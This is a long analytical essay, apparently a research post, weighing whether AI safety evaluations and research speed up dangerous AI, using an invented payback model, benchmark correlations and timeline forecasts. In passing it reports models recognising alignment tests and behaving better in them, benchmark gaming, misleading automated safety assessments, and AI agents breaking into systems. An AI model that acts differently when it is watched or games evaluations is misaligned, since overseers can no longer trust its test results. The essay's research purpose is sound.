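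*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 forum post by someone who had built one of METR's tasks, argues that the graph has probably increased the risk from AI. Its main evidence is a January 2026 article in which two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, relying on METR's data, recommended the performance of AI agents on long tasks as the "one exponential curve to bet on". The post also quotes an OpenAI employee who called the graph "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend", perhaps not entirely seriously.

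The post compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies invested enough to keep up with the predicted rate. If AI companies treat METR's trend as the pace they have to match, publishing it could help keep it going.

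Sequoia's article shows that investors used the graph to argue for AI investment, but a firm that already wanted to invest may have used it only as an illustration. At the growth rate assumed earlier for ChatGPT's effect, 1 percent more AI investment brings that investment forward by about 5 days. One percent of Habryka's range for 2023 is $2 billion to $5 billion, which seems a lot to attribute to one graph, and investment has grown since then. A tenth of that effect would still bring investment forward by half a day.

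The trend gives some evidence against a large effect. Rein says the time horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024, before METR published anything about it. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon had risen roughly sixfold in the nine months since publication, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. METR warns that people overstate the precision of these measurements, so the two rates may not differ. If the graph had sped up progress a lot, the change should have been visible, but an acceleration of a few days would not be.

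Developers could also train models to do well on METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of them, including a fairly short list of those that take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Many tasks of that length involve cybersecurity or machine learning, so a company could buy similar tasks from a supplier and train on them. OpenAI has said it targets both skills, but according to the post, companies probably have reasons for this other than METR's graph. In an online discussion of this worry, someone at a leading AI company agreed that the company cares about long tasks and AI research, but said that METR's benchmark wasn't the reason. The contributor to METR's tasks suspects that companies do try to improve their position on the graph.

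One METR researcher, speaking personally in that discussion, defended the project as highly beneficial overall. He argued that companies already believed AI could soon speed up its own development, while the public did not. If the graph's main effect had been to encourage companies, he said, they would be asking METR how to make better agents, and someone would have seen company plans that aimed for a 16-hour time horizon by a certain date. METR had also tried to limit the hype by keeping many of its tasks private, publishing no league table and not colouring the models on its graph by company.

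His first argument is good. If companies would have measured the same trend privately, the graph hardly changed what they knew, but it could still inform governments and voters. Investors are outsiders too, though, and may have learned as much from it as governments did. His second argument mainly rules out a large effect. An acceleration of two or three days would leave no such traces, and in the payback model that can be enough to decide whether a project does net good.

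### Forecasting by building larger models

The forecasters behind OpenAI's early work on scaling probably did speed up AI, because they went on to build what they had forecast. In a conversation Anthropic published in December 2024, Dario Amodei and his co-founder Chris Olah recalled why they had trained larger language models at OpenAI. Amodei said RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since smaller models were not clever enough for it to work. Olah added that they did the scaling work within the safety team Amodei had started, partly because they thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously.

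Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* explains that the computing used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of the company's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing, data or parameters. For computing, the law has this form:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, C is the computing used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. In the version published in 2020, α was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing lowered the loss by about 11 percent. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model can use this forecast to estimate how much the extra computing would improve it.

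Anthropic says the results helped justify what the team did next, and its founders recall moving on from scaling laws to GPT-3. This is stronger evidence of an effect than Sequoia's article, because the people who made the decision say what persuaded them. It still doesn't show how many days sooner AI advanced as a result. Other companies were already using far more computing each year, and one of them would presumably have noticed that larger models kept improving.

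The intended benefit took longer to appear. The founders remember senior US officials telling them at the White House in 2023 that the government was now paying attention to AI. That was four years after the scaling laws. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and probably did more than the scaling laws to get the officials' attention.

### Safety scores that rise with capabilities

Developers who train towards a safety benchmark might be expected to make their models safer. In 2024, *Safetywashing* tested whether the scores measured anything different from general ability:

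1. The team collected scores for 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and put them all on the same scale.
2. It found the weighted average of the twelve scores that best captures the differences between models. This average, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. It ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

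A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other. In every case a higher safety score means a safer model:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
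| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
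| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first five tests in the table have higher correlations than that, so they look like further tests of capability. The paper found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks it examined. It calls presenting a capability gain as progress on safety "safetywashing".

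The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they set out to test. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds together two amounts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of P(1 − P)

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether its answer is right (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Two models can both be perfectly calibrated, meaning they are right as often as their stated confidence implies, and still have different Brier scores. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, because it is right more often. In one study, ranking language models by Brier score gave a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while ranking them by calibration error alone gave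 20.1 percent.

These correlations come from comparing different models, so they do not show what happens when a researcher applies a safety method to one model. A method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and TruthfulQA might measure that gain well. The paper's reply is that researchers have often begun by comparing methods on the same model but stopped once a benchmark became popular. The paper recommends designing tests on which more capable models do not automatically score higher, and reporting the correlation for every new safety test.

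The results are also from 2024, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations. A METR study from November 2026 suggests another reason safety scores might now rise with capability. AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looks fake. A model that recognises a safety test could behave better in it than elsewhere.

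If a safety score rises automatically as models become more capable, most of the gain would have come with the next few models anyway, so a project that raises the score earns little credit in the payback model. If nine tenths of the yearly benefit in the original invented example would have come anyway, the benefit that counts falls from 0.01 points a year to 0.001, and the payback time rises from 4.5 years to 27. Work on sycophancy or dangerous knowledge deserves more credit, because those problems tended to get worse as models became more capable.

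### Decisions that tests have changed

Some companies have written rules that connect test results to safeguards. Amodei and Paul Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022, according to Anthropic's founders. They considered capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then replaced the single cap with a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stronger protections if a model reached it. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December.

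In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold that requires these protections, but the company could no longer rule it out, as it had with earlier models. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological and chemical risks with ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer on someone's behalf. Both companies had the safeguards in place at release, so very little time passed between the test results and the response. Anthropic first took such a precaution 20 months after publishing the policy that set its threshold, and OpenAI did so after 19 months. The wait was this long mostly because earlier models had been further from the threshold.

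Both tests changed how a company released a model. OpenAI went further with GPT-2 in 2019. After its staff found that the model could write convincing fake news, the company held back the full version for nine months while it released smaller ones.

Laws are harder to trace to a particular test. METR's January 2026 guide to AI regulation, written for company staff, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which gives evaluators' work a legal use. But legislators had many reasons to act, and no single test result seems to have led them to pass a law.

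Test results can also give people time to prepare. Rein says METR would become much more concerned at a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a week of work, because companies might then be able to hand weeks of AI research to AI systems. If the time horizon doubled every four months from GPT-5's 2 hours and 15 minutes, it would reach 40 hours after about 17 months. Rein doesn't consider 40 hours a firm threshold. One METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower even though they believed they were working faster, so AI systems with long time horizons may speed up research less than people expect.

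Reassuring test results may speed up AI development. A comment under *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1, that further development would pose low risk for about six months if trends continued. A cautious company might move faster after reading that. If the conclusion is correct, the extra speed adds little risk in the short term, but it still makes more dangerous models arrive sooner.

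Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as saying that METR and similar groups cannot build benchmarks fast enough or run all the assessments that companies and governments request. She thinks any "reasonable" civilisation would develop AI much more slowly, so she evidently does not see measuring AI as a substitute for slowing it down.

### A public benchmark and a private test

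The payback model can be applied to two invented projects: a public benchmark of how well AI agents do office work, and a private test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. As before, each day of acceleration raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points.

Suppose the public benchmark brings dangerous AI forward by 2 days, because developers use it as a target and investors read about the results. This raises the risk by 0.01 points. After six months governments begin to use the scores, which lowers the risk by 0.01 points for each year of use. One year of use offsets the harm, so the payback time is 1.5 years.

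But a benchmark stops being informative when the best models get nearly everything right. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says most benchmarks now reach this point within months, and very good ones after a year or two. If the invented benchmark lasts two years, it is in use for 1.5 years and lowers the risk by 0.005 points overall. If it lasts one year, it is in use for six months and raises the risk by 0.005 points, however late dangerous AI arrives. A shorter-lived benchmark might also do less harm, since developers would have less time to train towards it, but any investment it attracted at the start would remain.

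Investors can't see the results of the private test, and few companies want to sell a model that is good at making weapons, so suppose the test brings dangerous AI forward by only a tenth of a day. That raises the risk by 0.0005 points. Any benefit comes all at once, when the developer adds a safeguard. Suppose the test has a 10 percent chance of revealing a danger that other tests would miss, the developer then has a 50 percent chance of adding a safeguard, and the safeguard would lower the risk by 0.1 points. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 points, ten times the harm. The first safeguard came 19 months after OpenAI published its policy. If this project takes as long to produce one, the expected benefit outweighs the harm from then on, and the project does net harm only if dangerous AI arrives sooner.

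Keeping a test private would help less if the dangerous ability were also profitable. A test of whether AI can find flaws in software, or carry out AI research, contains the sort of tasks developers want for training. If a developer turned the private test into a training environment and this brought dangerous AI forward by 2 days, the harm would be 0.01 points, twice the expected benefit. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the test themselves and giving the developer only the results. They should also be wary of letting a developer pay for the test in exchange for owning it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

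Evaluators could also choose public tests that do some good when developers train towards them. The METR contributor who regrets working on general capability tests still admires METR's tests of monitorability, which measure how easily people can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. To raise its score, a company would have to make its agents easier to supervise or teach them to recognise the test. Evaluators would need to check which it had done, for example by comparing how the agents behave in the test with how they behave in ordinary work.

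## How does the time horizon change the verdict?

The invented test for biological weapons does net good unless dangerous AI arrives within about 19 months. The verdict on any safety project depends on time in some such way, but people use "time horizon" for three different things:

- The **arrival date (T)** is when dangerous AI first exists. Assessors can forecast it but can't choose it.
- The **assessment period** is the number of years of effects that an assessor decides to count.
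- The **discount rate** is how much less weight the assessor gives an effect for each year it lies in the future.

METR's time horizon for AI models is unrelated to all of these.

An assessment of safety research should end when dangerous AI arrives, because later benefits come too late. Climate researchers have no such end point, since no single event ends the harm from carbon, so they have to choose between periods such as 30 and 100 years. The original invented project causes 5 days of acceleration, with a lag of 2 years and a payback time of 4.5 years. If dangerous AI arrives in year 3, the project will have raised the risk by 0.015 points, but an assessor who counts ten years will record a 0.055-point fall by including seven years of benefits that come too late. If dangerous AI is instead decades away, a funder who judges every grant after three years will count projects like this one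 as harmful even though they would go on to lower the risk.

Discounting doesn't change the payback time of 4.5 years. The model measures harm and benefit as changes in the probability of catastrophe when dangerous AI arrives, so discounting shrinks both in the same proportion. An assessor who counted a separate benefit in each year of use, and discounted those benefits at 7 percent a year but not the harm, would get a payback time of about 5.3 years. That would be a mistake, because use in year 3 prevents no harm that year if dangerous AI doesn't yet exist.

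### One project, five arrival dates

With everything else fixed, the arrival date alone decides whether the original project does good or harm:

| Arrival (years from start) | Years of use | Reduction in risk from use (points) | Overall change in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | +0.015 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.08 | −0.055 |
| 25 | 23 | 0.23 | −0.205 |

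The project can raise the risk by at most 0.025 points, because it speeds up capabilities only once. The benefit has no such limit and grows for as long as people use the method.

The bottom row is the least believable, because a method invented now would have to keep lowering the risk at the same rate for 23 years. RLHF has lasted unusually long for a technique, and it is only nine years old. If the method stops lowering the risk further after five years of use, its benefit never exceeds 0.05 points and the net reduction in risk never exceeds 0.025 points, however late dangerous AI arrives.

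### When nobody knows the date

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives in year 2 and a 40 percent chance that it arrives in year 20. The project will probably never pay back, since year 2 comes before the payback time. Its expected effect is still good:

0.6 × 0.025 + 0.4 × (0.025 − 0.18) = −0.047 points

It seems right to go by this average rather than the likelier outcome. The overall probability of catastrophe is an average over the possible dates, so the project lowers that probability by 0.047 points. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore want the project to go ahead.

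Assessors who put a single date into the formula can easily get the wrong answer. The median date, year 2, makes the project look harmful. The average date, year 9.2, gives the correct answer only because neither possible date falls within the lag. If the early date were six months away instead of two years, the average would be 8.3 years and the formula would give a fall of 0.038 points. The true expected fall would still be 0.047 points, because a method that isn't ready in time does no good, however late it is.

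The discount rate starts to matter when the dates are uncertain, because it makes a catastrophe in year 20 count for less than one in year 2. At 5 percent a year, the expected fall shrinks to about 0.010 points, and above roughly 8 percent the project looks harmful. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be just as bad whenever it happened should use a rate of zero.

The verdict depends more on how long the method stays useful than on how much a day is worth when dangerous AI is near. A day may be worth more if dangerous AI is only two years off, since people will have done less safety work by then. But it would have to be worth about 0.021 points in that case, four times the usual value, to cancel the expected benefit. If the method stops helping after five years, however, the expected effect becomes a rise of 0.005 points, because most of the benefit in the 20-year case came from the later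 years.

### Projects that look better when AI arrives soon

A project can look worse if powerful AI arrives later. One participant in the 2023 debate about H3 thought that solving superposition, the storage of many concepts in shared neurons, would greatly help alignment in the short term but do net harm if powerful AI was far off, presumably because capability researchers would have more time to exploit the solution.

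The argument holds only if the spillover keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that solving superposition immediately lowers the risk by 0.03 points, but brings dangerous AI forward by 3 more days for every year that capability researchers can use it. If each of those days adds 0.005 points of risk, the harm grows by 0.015 points a year and equals the benefit after two years. The project therefore does net good only if dangerous AI arrives within two years. The risk is 0.015 points lower if it arrives in year 1, and 0.345 points higher if it arrives in year 25.

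The two patterns fit into one formula. Let Δ₀ be the acceleration a project causes at the start and s the days it adds each year. Once the lag is over:

change in risk = c × (Δ₀ + s × T) − b × (T − L)

A later date helps a project's case only if its benefit grows faster (b a year) than its harm (c × s a year). For the original project, the two rates are equal when s is 2 days. If its spillover grew by 1 day a year, its payback time would double to 9 years. If the spillover grew by more than 2 days a year, the project would never pay back.

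A slowly growing spillover is plausible for a basic insight. Anthropic published its work on induction heads in 2022, and large companies released models with layers descended from H3 about three years later. The spillover would probably stop growing at some point, because other people would eventually have had the same insight. If they would have solved superposition four years later, the head start adds 12 days and the harm stops at 0.06 points. The project is still harmful if dangerous AI arrives after those four years, because their solution would have provided the 0.03-point benefit anyway.

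The other half of the argument, that alignment benefits quickly, has weaker support. Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to undo superposition, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team found them less useful than it had hoped. The debate participant gave no figures for either effect.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project expects the soonest arrival. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

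Their biggest source was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI itself causing perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a large effect from AI less than a 4 percent chance. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic said the removed details could speed up other developers, so it was trying to limit the spillover from an evaluation.

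A panel surveyed in April and May gave much later dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expect it in 2047.

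Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is between the two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that such gains would continue for long.

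These forecasts are about different events, none of which is exactly the arrival of AI able to cause a global catastrophe. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI system could help someone make a biological weapon long before it met that standard, or escape from a company that had never sold it. Dangerous AI could therefore arrive well before 2050 even if the panel is right about AGI.

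Paul Christiano's latest forecast comes closer to fitting the payback model. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows AI down.

The next table shows what happens to two projects begun in January 2027 if dangerous AI arrives at the start of each year listed. For the AI Futures Project's "before 2028" forecast, the table uses the start of 2028, the latest date the forecast covers.

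| Forecast | Milestone | Year | Original project (points) | Superposition project (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 35–65% chance | All white-collar work automated | 2028 | +0.025 | −0.015 |
| Erdil, median | Full automation | 2040 | −0.085 | +0.165 |
| Superforecasters, median | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | −0.155 | +0.270 |
| Experts, median | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | −0.185 | +0.315 |

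Recent experience is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Before the survey had closed, METR reported just over 3 hours for an Anthropic model. But we can't infer from 18 months of underestimates how far to move a forecast for 2050.

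Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can still support the original project. If the chance of arrival within a year is 50 percent, the project needs an average of 5 years of use in the remaining cases to make up for its harm (0.025 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01)), which means arrival around year 7. With Christiano's one-in-three chance, it needs 3.75 years of use, and with the AI Futures Project's upper figure of 65 percent, it needs about 7 years of use.

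The AI Futures Project and Christiano also assume that nobody slows AI down much. A long pause would help the original project by giving people more time to use its method, provided they kept working on it. The pause would make the superposition project worse if capability researchers kept using its insight in the meantime. So somebody who expects a pause to succeed has more reason to fund slow safety research than somebody who expects a race.

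### Starting in 2017 and starting now

RLHF had the advantage of an early start. The earlier calculation gave it a lag of 5 years, from 2017 to InstructGPT in 2022. A research programme with the same lag that starts in 2027 would produce its first benefit in 2032. The table shows how many days of acceleration each could cause without raising the risk overall, if each year of use lowers the risk by 0.01 points:

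| Dangerous AI arrives | Begun in 2017 | Begun in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 days | 0 days |
| 2030 | 16 days | 0 days |
| 2040 | 36 days | 16 days |
| 2050 | 56 days | 36 days |

If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, RLHF will have had six years to lower the risk, while the new programme will have had none. A much shorter lag would help only a little. Work that starts in January 2027 and becomes useful after six months would have six months of use by 2028, enough to offset one day of acceleration.

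Each day lost to the new programme also matters more, since Christiano thinks a day mattered little in 2018. If a day now is worth twice the figure in the model, the programme's benefits justify losing only half as many days, or 8 if dangerous AI arrives in 2040.

The new programme may also cause less acceleration. ChatGPT surprised investors and set off a wave of investment. A new training method in 2027 seems less likely to set off another, because the companies it reaches will already be spending enormous sums on AI. The smaller acceleration could matter more than the late start if dangerous AI is still decades away. If dangerous AI arrives before the programme has produced anything useful, even a tiny spillover into capabilities does net harm.

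These comparisons go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 18 months in one quarter. A shift of that size is worth 0.015 points to the original project, so a project that looked set in January to reach payback with a year to spare could have looked harmful by April.

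### When AI does the research

A five-year lag might be a thing of the past if AI can do the research. In 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks. Their procedure had four main steps:

1. AI agents survey the published research on the problem.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and write the code. Another AI system checks the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
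3. The agents use each approved method to train a small model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program scores the result. The agents see one another's scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The team collected ideas from 28 safety researchers on seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers were paid $150.

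The comparison favors the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it. On three of the seven problems, every human idea scored zero, which is usually easy to beat. A later experiment is closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

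None of this removes the lag altogether. Suppose the original project's 2-year lag consists of 18 months of research and 6 months for people to check the method and start using it. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the lag falls to about 8 months and the payback time falls from 4.5 years to about 3.2. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that human institutions may not speed up along with AI, and that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years.

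The methods seem to have little capability spillover. If anything, they made the small models slightly worse, since scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The agents could have more spillover, because a system that proposes training methods and keeps whichever scores best could presumably work on coding or maths benchmarks as well as on deception. Someone who builds a better automated safety researcher may therefore also have built a better capability researcher. In the example, the shorter lag offsets only 2.7 extra days of acceleration, so if building the agents raises the project's total from 5 days to 8, automation makes its payback time longer.

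AI will also speed up capability research whatever safety researchers do, and the effect on the verdict depends on whether it speeds up safety research or capability research more. Suppose everything in the original example happens twice as fast. Dangerous AI arrives in year 5 instead of year 10, the lag is 1 year, and each year of use lowers the risk by 0.02 points. The project causes 2.5 days of acceleration, and each of those days adds twice as much risk. The project still lowers the risk by 0.055 points. But if dangerous AI arrives in year 5 and nothing else changes, the project lowers the risk by only 0.005 points.

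There are good reasons to expect capability research to gain more than safety research, because its results are easier to measure and companies will pay for them. One forum writer scored ten areas of AI research on how easily AI could speed them up, and expected most capability work to become ten times as fast before most safety work did. The exception was better algorithms for pretraining, which need a lot of computing power to test. The scores were personal judgements made in about a week. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own approach, because the more serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days, so testing a fix would take much longer than half an hour.

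*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could compare how well AI performs on safety and capability research tasks, or survey their staff to see whether AI helps the safety team as much as the pretraining team. These surveys would be cheap, but people are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. Controlled trials would give better evidence but cost more.

A fast result might also be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so people could miss the errors and release a dangerous system. An assessor who counted such a safety assessment as the first benefit would record a lag of a few weeks, even though the work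 had raised the risk. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, but their results therefore provide little evidence about other failures.

Some forecasters go further and expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI is good enough to do it. Christiano describes a similar hope, that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the assumption behind such plans, that a shortage of capable researchers is the main thing holding alignment research back and that the research will therefore speed up as AI improves. If the forecasters are right, the most useful projects to begin now are those that prepare for the critical period, for example by building tests that automated researchers can use. If the paper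 is right, waiting for that period would waste years in which slower safety work could have made up for the capabilities progress it caused.

Companies can give safety research a head start by letting it use each new model first. During the 14-day wait that Amodei announced, Anthropic can still use each new frontier model for safety research. Two weeks is long enough for seven consecutive 48-hour runs like those of Chen and colleagues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach extreme capabilities, in which case the head starts would add up to 84 days. That could be useful for problems that can be tested quickly, but it is hardly enough for problems that take days to show up.

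### Choosing the period afterwards

An assessor who picks the assessment period after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict without disputing the estimates of acceleration or benefit. The earlier estimates for RLHF include a yearly benefit of 0.01 points from 2022. Someone who accepts that RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by 56 days, the low end of Oliver Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, can still call it a success by counting benefits until 2060, when the risk is 0.10 points lower. Someone who accepts only 3 days, as in the calculation for Christiano's own work, can call it a failure by stopping at the start of 2023, when the risk is 0.005 points higher.

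Choosing a forecast gives the same freedom and looks more respectable. A team that wants money for the original project can cite the expert panel's forecast of 2050, and a team that wants to publish its solution to superposition can cite the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027. Both forecasts come from serious people, but each team would be citing the one that favors its project. A funder who approved both projects on the basis of these forecasts would be making contradictory assumptions, that dangerous AI is more than 20 years away and that it is imminent.

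The funder can remedy this by writing down one set of probabilities for the arrival date before looking at any project, and using it for all of them. The set should include early and late dates as well as a median, because the original project can have a good expected effect even when it will probably never pay back. The funder will need to revise the probabilities, perhaps several times a year at the current pace. Each time, it should update the results for every project, including those it has already paid for.

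## Will developers use the safety benefits?

A safety method reduces risk only if developers adopt it, pay for the computing power and staff it needs, and act on its results, which sometimes means holding back a model. Trees, by contrast, can grow back on abandoned farmland and absorb carbon without anyone's approval. The original invented project's yearly benefit of 0.01 percentage points already assumes a 50% chance that developers use the method. If they were certain to use it, the payback time would fall from 4.5 years to 3.25. With a 10% chance, it would rise to 14.5 years.

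A project's safety benefits and its capability spillovers both depend on whether developers choose to use the research. Companies rarely need persuading to use a technique that makes their models more capable, so the harm from speeding up capabilities is often more certain than the safety benefit.

### Careful companies and reckless ones

Some people in AI safety argue that safety research can even raise the risk if no law makes companies use it. Careful companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless companies ignore it and pull ahead. The argument has four premises:

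1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because it attracts investment and helps with their research.
2. Companies with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
3. A reckless company is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a careful one.
4. Without regulation, careful companies adopt more new safety methods than reckless ones do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to build dangerous AI first. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company wins and 30 percent if the reckless one does. Researchers then publish a method that removes a fifth of the risk for any company that uses it:

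| What happens | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if the reckless company is first | Chance that the reckless company is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Only the careful company uses it, and slows down | 8% | 30% | 60% | 21.2% |
| Only the careful company uses it, at no cost in speed | 8% | 30% | 50% | 19% |
| Only the careful company uses it, and its products improve | 8% | 30% | 45% | 17.9% |
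| A law makes both use it | 8% | 24% | 50% | 16% |

The method works in every case, but the overall risk rises if using it slows the careful company enough. In this example, the research does net harm if the reckless company's chance of being first goes above about 55 percent.

The claim that careful companies are slower is probably the weakest premise, though it has some support. Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test can mean weeks of tracing the fault and retraining the model. Careful companies may also lose business. After a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products.

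But safety work may directly slow a company down only a little. In Gan's scenario, where the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power, a company that moved a tenth of that power to safety would slow down by about 5 percent and lose about 19 days of progress in a year. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, which has a reputation for taking more care than its rivals, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR estimate. That estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so the company might have been faster still without its safety work.

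Nineteen days would matter more if leaders kept pulling further ahead, as the first premise implies. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt this. Companies that are behind can train on the leading model's outputs (distillation), and governments with enough resources can probably steal the model itself. Distillation and theft will help less if AI soon does most of the research, because the leader may then improve its models faster than anyone can copy them.

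Adoption is also less uneven than the argument assumes. A reckless company has as much reason as a careful one to adopt safety methods that improve its products, such as RLHF and process supervision. Because these methods improve products, they also have capability spillovers. Methods that only add delay, such as a month of extra testing, cause little acceleration, but reckless companies will skip them. Regulation therefore seems most valuable for safety research with small spillovers.

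Companies also adopt safety measures to protect their reputations. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Ten days earlier, Fortune (2026) had described two of them as competing to look the most concerned about safety, without slowing down so much that customers would leave. This suggests that concern for reputation can lead companies to adopt safety methods up to the point where they would lose sales, which may be well short of what is needed.

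It is hard to believe that careful companies would make the world safer by spending less on safety, as the argument implies if taken without qualification. Its proponents generally draw the milder conclusion that funders should spend more on policy work. Research and regulation also depend on each other, because a law can't require a test that nobody has developed.

Another version of the argument is that safety teams might make AI look safer to governments and customers than it is, so that outsiders let companies keep building stronger systems. Whether this happens depends on what the teams find and whether they can talk about it. After AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. Their request was hardly reassuring, although the break-ins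 seem to have prompted it more than any research result did.

### Warnings that nobody can act on

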